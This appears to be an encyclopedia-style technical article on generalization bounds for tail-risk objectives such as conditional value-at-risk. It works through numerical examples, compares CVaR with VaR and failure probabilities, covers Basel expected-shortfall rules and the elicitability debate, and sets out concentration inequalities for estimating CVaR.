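# Generalization bounds for tail-risk objectives such as conditional value-at-risk

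## What is a tail risk, and what does a generalization bound say about it?

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model built from a finite set of examples will perform on new ones. It usually measures performance by the average loss, where the loss is a number for how bad each outcome is, and its theorems bound that average over new cases. A tail risk summarises only the largest losses. The tail risk that machine learning researchers use most is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, so α = 0.01 means the worst 1%. A generalization bound for CVaR uses the CVaR of a sample to give an upper limit on the CVaR of the population the sample represents.

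Tail risk matters because a system can improve on average while still making rare but disastrous mistakes. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) gives the examples of a self-driving car that passes another vehicle a few centimetres too close and a slightly excessive dose of a dangerous compound.

### Losses, samples and the form of a bound

A loss is a number that measures how bad one outcome is. For an image classifier, it might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; for a chatbot, it might be a toxicity score for a single reply. Losses here lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and higher numbers are worse. A guarantee covers only what the chosen loss measures, so a bound on a toxicity score does not cover harm that the score misses.

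When a fixed model h is applied to cases drawn at random from a distribution P, its loss L is a random quantity whose distribution describes how often each value occurs. The true risk summarizes that distribution in one number, which in ordinary theory is the mean E[L]. Since P is unknown, a tester draws n cases, records the losses L₁, …, Lₙ and computes the same summary on them to get the empirical risk. The standard assumption is that the sample is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case comes from P and no draw influences another. Later cases must also come from P. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) points out that if the sample had no relation to later cases, a tester could learn nothing about them from it.

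A generalization bound then has this form:

With probability at least 1 − δ, true risk ≤ empirical risk + error term.

The simplest case is the mean loss of one model that the tester fixed before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded numbers, gives an error term of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 losses and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.039, so if the empirical mean is 0.2, the true mean is at most 0.239 with 95% confidence.

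The probability in this statement refers to the draw of the sample. A tester might happen to draw only easy cases, and then the bound may be false. The parameter δ limits the probability of drawing a sample for which the bound fails. It is different from α, which sets the fraction of cases that count as the tail. For example, a bound with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 concerns the worst 1% of cases and fails for at most 5% of samples.

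If a developer picks the model because it did well on the same sample, the error term has to grow to allow for the search, by an amount that depends on how rich the class of candidate models was. A second type of guarantee, which Holland and Tanabe take as the classical goal, bounds the excess risk, the amount by which the learned model's true risk exceeds that of the best model in the class. Under this guarantee, the excess risk is at most some ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

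In almost all of this tradition, "risk" has meant the mean loss. Holland and Tanabe trace this usage to Abraham Wald, who from 1939 onward recast statistics as the minimisation of expected loss, and then to a 1971 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis on how closely observed frequencies match probabilities across a class of events at once. Leslie Valiant's work later brought the requirement of a stated accuracy at a stated confidence into computer science. But the form of the bound doesn't require the mean, so one can use another summary of the loss distribution instead.

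### The worst fraction of cases

Take a system with ten equally likely losses:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0

The mean loss is 0.2. A system that lost exactly 0.2 every time would have the same mean, so the two would be equally good by the standard of ordinary learning theory.

Value-at-risk (VaR) at tail level α is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds in at most a fraction α of cases. This is the smallest t with P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α, or the (1 − α)-quantile of the loss L. For α = 0.2, VaR is also 0.2, because only the losses 0.6 and 1.0 exceed it, and they make up exactly a fifth of the cases. Any lower threshold would leave at least three losses above it.

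CVaR at the same level is the average over that worst fifth, (0.6 + 1.0)/2 = 0.8, which is four times the mean. If the 0.6 rose to 1.0, VaR would not change but CVaR would rise to 1.0, a difference that matters when choosing which quantity to guarantee. CVaR falls to the mean as α approaches 1 and rises to the largest possible loss as α approaches 0.

| Tail level α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
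| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the row for α = 0.25, the tail is two and a half of the ten cases, so the calculation counts the two worst losses in full and the third worst by half: (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2)/2.5 = 0.68. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, work through the same kind of case with six equally likely losses and a tail of 5/12. The two worst losses get weight 2/5 each and the third worst gets 1/5.

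This splitting is why a popular shorthand for CVaR, the mean loss given that the loss is at least VaR, can be wrong. On the ten losses at α = 0.2, the shorthand gives (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 = 0.6 because it includes the loss equal to VaR. The shorthand is correct for losses with a continuous distribution, where no single value has positive probability, but the distribution of a finite sample is never continuous. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, reports that the discrepancy sometimes causes confusion, and advises describing the quantity to practitioners as the average of the worst outcomes while keeping the exact formula as the underlying definition.

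### Two equivalent formulas

The exact formula that most proofs use comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊] / α }

η is a candidate threshold, and (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds it, or zero if it does not. At α = 0.2 and η = 0.2, two of the ten losses exceed the threshold, by 0.4 and 0.8. The expected excess is 1.2/10 = 0.12, so the expression equals 0.2 + 0.12/0.2 = 0.8, which is the correct value. No other η gives a lower value. For example, η = 0 gives 1.0, η = 0.1 gives 0.85, and η = 1.0 gives 1.0. Every η from 0.2 to 0.6 gives 0.8, because no loss lies strictly between those values.

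The minimum is at the quantile because of how the two terms change with η. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of cases above η, divided by α. The sum therefore falls while more than a fraction α of cases lie above η and rises once fewer do. Its minimum is where the share is α, which is the definition of VaR. Royset interprets η as money that a firm sets aside now against an uncertain future cost, where each unit of later shortfall hurts 1/α times as much as a unit set aside now.

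For any fixed η, the expression in braces is an ordinary expected value, so a training algorithm can adjust the model and η together without first computing a quantile.

The second formula, the dual form, describes CVaR as a worst case over reweighted versions of the distribution:

CVaR = max of E[qL] over all weights q with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1

The weight q is the density of the new distribution relative to the old one, or the factor by which each case becomes more or less common. At α = 0.2 the cap is 5, so the probability of each of the ten losses can rise from 1/10 to at most 1/2. The mean loss is highest, at 0.8, when the losses of 1.0 and 0.6 each have probability 1/2. At α = 0.25 the cap is 4, and the highest mean is again 0.68, with probability 0.4 on each of the two worst losses and 0.2 on the third worst.

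Royset explains the equivalence with two imaginary decision makers who always reach the same number. "Mr. Averse" trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes, so he compares options by CVaR. "Ms. Ambiguous" cares only about averages but distrusts the probabilities, so she computes the worst average that any reweighting within the cap can produce.

The dual form shows that an upper bound on CVaR also bounds the mean loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the cases, whether or not the subgroup is known in advance. Restricting to a subgroup of share s multiplies the probability of each member by 1/s, which is within the dual form's cap of 1/α when s is at least α. The bound also applies to the mean loss if the mix of cases changes after deployment, as long as no kind of case becomes more than 1/α times as common as before.

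### Why textbook bounds do not apply directly

In an ordinary sample mean, each loss contributes its own value divided by n, regardless of the other losses. Concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's rely on this. But in an empirical CVaR, each loss's contribution depends on the other losses. Suppose the ten losses above are a sample, and one of the five zeros changes to 0.9. The worst two losses are now 0.9 and 1.0, so the tail average rises to 0.95 and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The loss of 0.6, which used to supply a large part of the tail average, no longer counts toward it, even though its value has not changed.

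Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe the threshold as endogenous, meaning that the data determine it. An error in the estimated quantile therefore affects the estimated tail average, and analyses that treat the objective as a fixed average of losses omit this effect. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula provides part of a proof. If η were fixed before seeing the data, the empirical version of the expression in braces would be an average of independent terms, and Hoeffding's inequality would apply. But the empirical CVaR uses whichever η minimizes the expression on that same sample, so a proof has to cover all candidate thresholds at once or find a way to avoid doing so. Dividing by α makes this harder because it magnifies every fluctuation in the excess losses, and only about nα of the n cases fall in the tail.

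Taking the minimum on the sample also biases the estimate. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, observe that the empirical value tends to fall below the true one for CVaR and a wider family of risks with the same structure. If we draw five cases from the ten-loss system at random, with replacement, the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.2 is the largest loss in the draw, because one fifth of five cases is a single case. Averaged over all possible draws, that estimate is about 0.61, while the true CVaR is 0.8. The sample mean is unbiased and averages exactly 0.2. With small samples, then, the empirical CVaR will usually understate the system's tail risk, so it needs an added error term.

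### Origins and notation

CVaR came out of finance, where banks and insurers needed to know how much to hold in reserve to cover bad losses. Several groups arrived at closely related quantities around 2000, so it is also called expected shortfall, tail value-at-risk, average value-at-risk and superquantile, a name deliberately chosen to avoid financial vocabulary. Rockafellar and Uryasev coined the term conditional value-at-risk in their 2000 paper on investment portfolios, which also suggested uses outside finance. A follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete losses, including those that arise from finite samples.

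Within a few years, machine learning researchers began using CVaR, at first to build classifiers. Gotoh and Takeda (2004), in *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*, used it to choose a line separating two classes of points. Takeda and Sugiyama (2008), in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, then showed that an existing classifier of this type already minimised the CVaR of the margin errors, which measure how far each training point lies toward the wrong side of the boundary. They also proved bounds on the classifier's rate of mistakes on new data, using CVaR only as a means of bounding that rate.

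The first bounds on CVaR applied to a single fixed random quantity, and Mhammedi and colleagues credit the earliest to a 2007 paper by Brown. Guarantees for the CVaR of a learned model came later. Lee and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020 and found only a few, each of which required a particular kind of algorithm, a restricted class of models or extra smoothness assumptions. Most of the general theory dates from 2020 or later.

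Papers differ in what they use α for. Here it is the tail fraction, as it is for Mhammedi, Lee, Mulumudi and their colleagues. Royset uses α for the complement, so a level of 0.95 means the worst 5%. Holland and Tanabe write the complement as β. Takeda and Sugiyama do too, but they use α for the loss threshold and ν for the tail fraction. The tutorial by Sarykalin and colleagues uses both conventions. It defines CVaR with α as the complement, and a page later reproduces a formula of Acerbi's in which α is the tail fraction. A reader who applied the tutorial's definition of VaR to that formula would average the smallest losses. In any of these papers, α is the tail fraction if the factor in front of the expected excess is 1/α, and the complement if the factor is 1/(1 − α).

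## Which quantity should be certified: a failure probability, a quantile or a tail average?

To give a guarantee about bad outcomes, a tester can bound CVaR, VaR, or the exceedance probability P(L ≥ t), which is the probability that the loss L reaches a threshold t. The choice affects what the guarantee rules out and what the tester must assume to give it.

### What each number leaves out

Take three systems that have zero loss in almost every case. System A loses 0.2 in 1% of cases, system B loses 1 in 1% of cases, and system C loses 1 in 0.2% of cases. At α = 0.01 the numbers are:

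| System | P(L ≥ 0.1) | P(L ≥ 1) | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.2 |

VaR is 0 for all three, because none has a positive loss in more than 1% of cases. It therefore doesn't reflect that B's failures are five times as bad as A's. In *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) call this disregard for the severity of extreme losses one of the two most important criticisms of VaR. The exceedance probability at t = 0.1 also fails to distinguish A from B, and a tester using that threshold would not learn how far losses exceed it.

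CVaR at this level distinguishes A from B but not from C. It averages over the tail, so a mild loss in every tail case counts the same as a total loss in a fifth of them. Anyone for whom a loss of 1 means an irreversible accident would still prefer A to C.

VaR at level α is at most t exactly when the exceedance probability P(L > t) is at most α, so a bound on either quantity converts into a bound on the other.

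### What the tester has to assume

To bound an exceedance probability, it is enough to count how many of n independent draws have losses of at least t. This count follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown parameter is the exceedance probability. If every observed loss is below t, the number of cases needed depends on the target probability and δ, not on the sizes of the losses.

VaR can also be bounded without assumptions about the distribution of losses. The largest of n sampled losses is below VaR only if all n are, and each is below VaR with probability at most 1 − α. The sample maximum is therefore an upper bound on VaR with probability at least 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

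No such bound exists for CVaR, because a loss too rare to appear in the sample can still be large enough to dominate the tail average. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) studies how to find the least risky of several options by sampling them. It solves the VaR version for arbitrary distributions, but shows that for CVaR no finite expected number of samples is enough without some restriction on the distributions. The restriction it uses is a known limit on a moment, the average of the loss raised to some power above 1. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) likewise assumes either light tails or a bounded moment. The limit cannot be inferred from the data, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, because two distributions can be almost indistinguishable and still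 have very different moments.

Losses between 0 and 1 avoid the difficulty because their maximum is known, though only because whoever designed the scale chose one.

### From a tail average to a failure probability

A bound on CVaR also limits how often large losses occur. Suppose losses are never negative, CVaR at level α is below t, and p stands for P(L ≥ t). If p were α or more, the worst fraction α of cases would consist entirely of losses of at least t, and their average could not be below t. So p is less than α, and every case with a loss of at least t lies inside the tail. Those cases contribute at least p·t/α to the tail average and the remaining tail cases contribute at least zero, so CVaR is at least p·t/α. Rearranged, this is

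P(L ≥ t) ≤ α · CVaR / t, provided CVaR < t

With α = 0.01, CVaR ≤ 0.2 and t = 1, the right-hand side is 0.002. System C reaches this value exactly, so CVaR alone cannot give a sharper bound. The condition on t is necessary because a system that always loses 0.2 also has a CVaR of 0.2, but at t = 0.1 the formula would give 0.02 when the true probability is 1.

Markov's inequality, the standard bound of this kind, uses the mean: P(L ≥ t) ≤ E[L]/t. The product α · CVaR is the part of the mean that comes from the worst fraction α of cases, so it cannot exceed the mean, and the CVaR bound is at least as tight wherever it applies. For the system that always loses 0.2, Markov's inequality gives 0.2 at t = 1, a hundred times the CVaR bound of 0.002. Matching that bound would require a mean of 0.002, and frequent small losses unrelated to disasters can easily push the mean higher.

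A single CVaR bound also bounds the failure probability at every higher threshold, simultaneously and with the same confidence. At α = 0.01, for example, CVaR ≤ 0.2 implies P(L ≥ 0.5) ≤ 0.004 and P(L ≥ 0.25) ≤ 0.008. Bounding CVaR from a failure probability requires an upper bound on the loss. If losses are at most 1 and P(L ≥ t) ≤ p, with p ≤ α, then CVaR is at most t + (p/α)(1 − t). For p = 0.002, t = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this gives 0.28.

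### Pass-or-fail losses

Many tests record only whether an output failed. If the loss is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, then

CVaR = min(1, p/α)

and VaR is 0 when p ≤ α and 1 when p > α. While p is below α, the tail contains all the failures plus some harmless cases, and its average is p/α. Once p reaches α the tail is all failures, and CVaR stays at 1 however much further p rises. At α = 0.01, failure rates of 1% and 30% have the same CVaR.

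A tester with pass-or-fail data should certify the failure probability p. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, CVaR gives no information beyond p, and it gives less when p exceeds α because it then stays at 1. CVaR is also harder to interpret, because dividing by α = 0.01 turns an uncertainty of 0.001 in p into one of 0.1 in CVaR.

CVaR is useful when losses vary in degree and their numerical sizes are meaningful. It rates A and C as equally risky because it treats one loss of 1 as equivalent to five losses of 0.2. If a grader's scores only rank outputs from better to worse, that equivalence has no basis. VaR and exceedance probabilities need only the ranking, because changing the scale without changing the order moves their thresholds along with the scores and leaves the same cases on each side.

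### Buffered probability of exceedance

Engineers often design a structure to a permitted failure probability, so they face the severity problem too. In 2010 Rockafellar and Royset proposed using a "buffered" failure probability instead. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) gives the rationale: probabilities are the inverse of quantiles, and CVaR improves on quantiles, so the inverse of CVaR might improve on probabilities.

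The buffered probability of exceedance (bPOE) at threshold t is the fraction of cases, taken from the worst down, whose average loss is exactly t. In the earlier example of ten equally likely losses, the worst two, 0.6 and 1.0, average 0.8, so bPOE at t = 0.8 is 0.2. The ordinary exceedance probability is 0.1, since only one loss reaches 0.8. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) splits the buffered probability into the probability of failure and that of near-failure. In the example, the loss of 1.0 is the failure and the loss of 0.6 is the near-failure, each with probability 0.1.

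A formula for bPOE follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. CVaR at level α is at most t if some η satisfies η + E[(L − η)₊]/α ≤ t, which rearranges to α ≥ E[(L − η)₊]/(t − η). The smallest α that works is

bPOE = min over η < t of E[(L − η)₊] / (t − η)

Setting η = 0 gives Markov's bound, E[L]/t, so bPOE is Markov's inequality applied to the loss above η, with η chosen to make the bound as small as possible. At t = 0.9 in the ten-loss example, the true exceedance probability is 0.1, bPOE is 0.133, the conversion from CVaR at α = 0.2 gives 0.178, and Markov's inequality gives 0.222. The four values always come in this order if the losses are non-negative and t is above the CVaR used for the conversion.

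The buffered probability (bPOE) is more practical for design and training because the ordinary failure probability is hard to optimise on a finite sample. A small change to a model usually moves no loss across the threshold, so the failure count stays the same and gives the optimiser no signal. *Gradients and Subgradients of Buffered Failure Probability* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as either zero or undefined. However, bPOE overstates the failure probability. In at least one setting, this overstatement becomes unimportant. *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities* (2019) shows that, for averages of many independent variables, the ordinary and buffered probabilities shrink at the same exponential rate under certain conditions.

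For thresholds t between the mean and the largest possible loss, bPOE at t is at most α exactly when CVaR at level α is at most t. Certifying bPOE therefore amounts to certifying CVaR and stating the result as a probability, and it needs the same assumption about the size of losses. However, *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* notes that minimising bPOE leads to a different design from minimising CVaR.

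### Coherence

Finance researchers have argued over these quantities for longer than machine learning researchers have. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions for a risk measure and called measures that meet them coherent. If one position loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk must be at least as high. Adding the same loss to every outcome must raise the risk by exactly that amount, and doubling every loss must double the risk. The fourth condition, subadditivity, requires the risk of two positions held together to be no more than the sum of their separate risks.

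CVaR meets all four conditions, but VaR fails the last. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each of which loses 1 with probability 0.04. At α = 0.05, each loan has a VaR of 0. The probability that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 0.078, which exceeds 0.05, so the pair has a VaR of 1. If the bank set a VaR limit for each loan officer, every officer could have a VaR of 0 while the bank as a whole had a positive VaR. Each loan has a CVaR of 0.8, and the pair has a CVaR of about 1.03, which is less than the sum of 1.6.

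When a product's loss is the sum of its components' losses, a developer can bound the product's CVaR by adding the components' CVaRs, without knowing how their failures are related. Adding VaRs also gives a valid threshold, but with a weaker guarantee. For example, if two components each exceed their VaR with probability at most 1%, their total loss exceeds the sum of the two VaRs with probability at most 2%.

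### The Basel change

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national supervisors agree on capital rules for banks, long based its market-risk rules on VaR at the 99% level (α = 0.01). After the financial crisis, its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed moving to expected shortfall, the usual name for CVaR in banking. The second version (2013) set the level at 97.5% (α = 0.025), and the Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change.

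The Basel Committee replaced value-at-risk (VaR) with expected shortfall mainly because VaR does not capture tail risk. It chose the 97.5% level because expected shortfall at that level captures broadly the same level of risk as VaR at 99%, with generally more stable model output and often less sensitivity to extreme observations. For a normal distribution the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The difference grows when extreme losses are more common. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of such losses, expected shortfall is 5.04 and VaR is 4.54.

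The stability of tail averages is disputed. Emmer and colleagues report a result by Cont and others that subadditivity conflicts with robustness, measured by how far one added data point can move the estimate. They reply that extreme values in finance and insurance are real, and that insurers may well record large claims more accurately than small ones. This reply is weaker for AI systems whose losses come from an automated grader, because an extreme score may be the grader's mistake.

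### The dispute over backtesting

A second objection concerned backtesting, or checking risk forecasts against what later happened. It was based on a property called elicitability. A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring rule, a penalty computed from the forecast and the outcome, whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast is correct. Squared error does this for the mean, and absolute error with separate weights for overestimates and underestimates does it for a quantile. Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that no scoring rule does it for CVaR.

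The proof uses mixtures. The expected penalty under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of the penalties under each, so a forecast that is best for both must also be best for the mixture. CVaR violates this requirement. At α = 0.01, system C and the system that always loses 0.2 both have a CVaR of 0.2. If a developer sends half of all cases to each, the loss is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0.2 with probability 0.5, so the worst 1% averages (0.001 × 1 + 0.009 × 0.2)/0.01 = 0.28. In deployment, two systems that each pass a CVaR limit can therefore fail it when they share the traffic.

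Gneiting concluded that it was unclear how to assess and compare CVaR forecasts. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) extended this conclusion to bank supervision, arguing that supervisors cannot backtest CVaR by comparing forecasting errors, as they can for VaR, because no function can define such an error for CVaR.

The main reply, *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015), proved that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions, even though expected shortfall alone is not. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula makes this plausible, because a single minimisation yields both quantities.

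Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) consider what this means for banks in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*. Ranking competing models requires elicitability, though testing whether one model's forecasts are correct does not. The joint score makes such a ranking possible. Their simulations covered 250 trading days, repeated 10,000 times, and included a case where a bank's own model ignored information that the standard model used. Traditional tests tended to accept the bank's model, because they check a model only against the information it uses. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that the comparison is limited to forecasts of value-at-risk and expected shortfall together.

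Emmer and colleagues suggested testing expected shortfall through four quantiles, each of which supervisors can check with existing VaR methods. They also examined expectiles, which are both coherent and elicitable, but found insufficient evidence for replacing expected shortfall with them. One drawback is that expectiles can give credit for diversification to positions that rise and fall together.

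The objection that CVaR is not elicitable matters little for generalization bounds. A bank's portfolio changes daily, so each forecast can be checked against only one outcome from its own distribution. By contrast, a tester who draws many losses from one fixed system can estimate its CVaR directly, and can compare two systems by their estimates. Elicitability would matter for a model that predicts a separate CVaR for each input, because each prediction could then be checked against only one outcome.

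Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, as it stood in August 2026, banks that use their own models compute capital from expected shortfall, a tail average, at 97.5% but backtest with VaR, a quantile. For the bank as a whole, supervisors count the days in a 250-day trading year on which the loss exceeds the 99% VaR. An accurate model should average 2.5 such days. Up to four raise no concern, and ten or more lead to a higher capital requirement or the loss of permission to use the model.

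The Basel Committee requires banks to calculate VaR for losses from borrowers' defaults at 99.9% over one year, a level that losses should exceed about once in a thousand years if the model is accurate. The Committee accepts that standard backtesting cannot validate such a model, so banks have to rely more heavily on indirect methods such as stress tests and scenario analyses, which must go beyond historical events.

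## How well can the tail average of one fixed system be estimated?

A tester needs to know how many runs a given tail level requires. In the simplest case, the tester fixes the system before drawing any test cases, and losses lie between 0 and 1. Concentration inequalities then limit how far the empirical CVaR can fall below the true CVaR.

### Where the rate comes from

When η is VaR, CVaR equals η + E[(L − η)₊]/α, so a tester who knew VaR would only have to estimate the mean of (L − η)₊/α. This variable can be as large as 1/α. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the variable's range and bounds the error by (1/α)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 10,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.22, which exceeds the largest possible loss.

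The range is a poor guide here because (L − η)₊ is zero in almost every case. It is positive only when the loss exceeds VaR, which happens in at most a fraction α of cases, and even then it is at most 1. Its mean square is therefore at most α. Dividing by α divides the mean square by α², so

variance of (L − η)₊/α ≤ α/α² = 1/α

and the average of n independent copies has variance at most 1/(αn). Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, turns this into an error of

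√(2 ln(1/δ)/(αn)) + ln(1/δ)/(3αn)

or 0.25 for the same numbers. The first term dominates unless αn is small, so the error is of order √(ln(1/δ)/(αn)). In the earlier example of ten equally likely losses, at α = 0.2, the variance is 1.64. That is well under the limit of 5, but it is still 16 times the variance of the loss itself.

In practice the threshold must also be chosen from the sample. The resulting estimate is rarely much too high, because the sample minimum cannot exceed the sample value at the true VaR. Underestimation is the dangerous error, and it is harder to rule out. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) rules it out using a version of Bernstein's inequality that holds for all thresholds simultaneously. The excess over the chosen threshold also averages at most α on the sample, so much the same variance argument applies. The error in either direction is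 then at most a constant times √(ln(4/δ)/(αn)), and no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. Mansouri does not specify the constant, so the result gives the rate but not a numerical error bound for a particular sample.

### Effective tail sample size

The mean of m losses has an error of order 1/√m. A CVaR estimate from n losses has an error of order 1/√(nα), so it is about as uncertain as a mean estimated from nα losses. This is why Mansouri treats nα as the effective tail sample size. At α = 0.01, 10,000 test cases give an effective tail sample size of about 100. Estimating a tail ten times rarer with the same error takes ten times as many cases, and halving the error at a given α takes four times as many.

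When nα is 1 or less, the empirical CVaR is just the largest loss in the sample. Troop (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, criticizes sample averages at very extreme levels because little data lies above VaR, and instead fits a parametric curve to the largest losses.

A small nα also makes the estimate sensitive to individual losses. Mansouri proves that changing one of the n losses can move the empirical CVaR by up to 1/(nα), but a mean by at most 1/n. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.01, the estimated CVaR can rise by 0.1 if an automated grader scores one output as 1 instead of 0.

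### Bounds with explicit constants

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved inequalities for losses with a continuous distribution and known lower and upper limits. Pariente and Indelman (2025) restate them in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*. For losses in [0, 1], the true CVaR exceeds the empirical one by more than √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)) with probability at most δ. When the estimate is too high, the error term is (1/α)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the same as Hoeffding's. A safety guarantee requires only the first bound, which already had the right dependence on α.

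Wang and Gao extended that dependence to both directions in 2010, as Mhammedi and colleagues report, but they still needed limits on both sides of the loss. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, refined their inequality. Rescaled to losses in [0, 1], and for samples without ties in which nα is a whole number, the refined version limits the probability of an error of ε or more, in either direction, to

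6 exp(−4nαε²/(10 + 3.2ε))

The exponent contains nα where an inequality for the mean would have n.

### Confidence bands on the distribution function

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, took a different route. They start from the distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability of a loss of at most x, and from its sample version, the share of sampled losses at or below x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample share exceeds F(x) by no more than

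ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

at every x simultaneously, provided δ is at most 0.5. The worst distribution that fits this band takes a share ε of the probability away from the smallest sampled losses and places it on the largest possible loss. Its CVaR is an upper bound on the true one. Pariente and Indelman put the result in a form that is easy to read. For losses of at most 1 and α > ε,

CVaR at level α ≤ (ε/α) · 1 + (1 − ε/α) · (empirical CVaR at level α − ε)

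So a share ε/α of the tail is given the maximum loss of 1, and the rest of the tail consists of the worst losses in the sample. If α ≤ ε, the whole tail is given the maximum loss and the bound is 1.

This method needs no continuity assumption and no lower limit on the loss, but it gives no bound if the loss has no upper limit. The original paper stated that the bound does not depend on the upper limit. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this to the lower limit.

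With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.039. Suppose the sample matches the ten-loss system exactly, with 100 cases at each value. At α = 0.2, the empirical CVaR is 0.8 and the band gives an upper bound of 0.877. Brown's error term is 0.32 here, so Brown's bound would exceed 1 even if the losses were continuous. In Thomas and Learned-Miller's experiments, their upper bound was also significantly tighter than Brown's in most cases.

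At small α the order reverses. For any α below 0.039, 1,000 cases give a DKW bound of 1, whatever the sample looks like. The number of cases needed to keep the error below 0.1 with δ = 0.05 shows how fast the gap opens:

| Bound | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 20,500 | 205,000 | 2.05 million |
| Kagrecha and colleagues | 12,400 | 124,000 | 1.24 million |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller, worst case | 15,000 | 1.5 million | 150 million |

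For the mean loss, Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 samples. The DKW method does worst when the sampled losses near the tail threshold are close to zero, because moving them to 1 then raises the tail average the most. This is also the most likely situation for a system that rarely fails.

The weakness comes from the band's constant width. If all 1,000 sampled losses are zero and α = 0.01, the DKW bound on CVaR is 1. Yet a tester can conclude from the count of positive losses, with 95% confidence, that a positive loss has probability at most 0.003, since a higher probability would have produced at least one positive loss in more than 95% of samples of this size. Losses are at most 1, so CVaR is at most 0.003/0.01 = 0.3.

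The share of sampled cases that fall below a threshold fluctuates most when the threshold is in the middle of the distribution. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of this share is 0.016 where the true share is 50% and 0.003 where it is 99%. The DKW band has the same width everywhere, so it must be wide enough for the middle. A band that narrows toward the extremes has a width of order √(α/n) in the region that CVaR depends on. Dividing this width by α gives 1/√(αn), which is the rate from the variance calculation, apart from a small allowance for covering all levels at once.

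Other arguments that compare whole distributions have the same drawback. Prashanth and Bhat show that the CVaRs of two distributions differ by at most 1/α times their Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two distribution functions. That area includes differences at ordinary losses, which don't affect the tail, and the bound multiplies these by 1/α too. The argument is still useful for unbounded losses because it doesn't require a known range.

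### Smaller errors for safer systems

The error terms of Brown and of Wang and Gao are the same size whether the true CVaR is 0.9 or 0.01. The variance calculation suggests that they could be smaller when CVaR is small. Since (L − η)₊ is at most 1, its mean square is at most its mean. At η = VaR, that mean is α(CVaR − η), which is at most α · CVaR. The variance of (L − η)₊/α is therefore at most CVaR/α, which at a fixed α shrinks in proportion to CVaR.

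Mhammedi and colleagues proved an inequality with this property, using a reduction of CVaR to an ordinary mean. Write C for the true CVaR and m for nα/ln(1/δ). For losses in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

C − empirical CVaR ≤ max{ √(12C/(5m)), 3/m } + C · ( √(1/(2m)) + 1/(3m) )

The first square-root term is the main error, and it has C where earlier bounds had the range of the loss. The 3/m term is the largest when C is close to zero, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The last term comes from the reduction and is also proportional to C.

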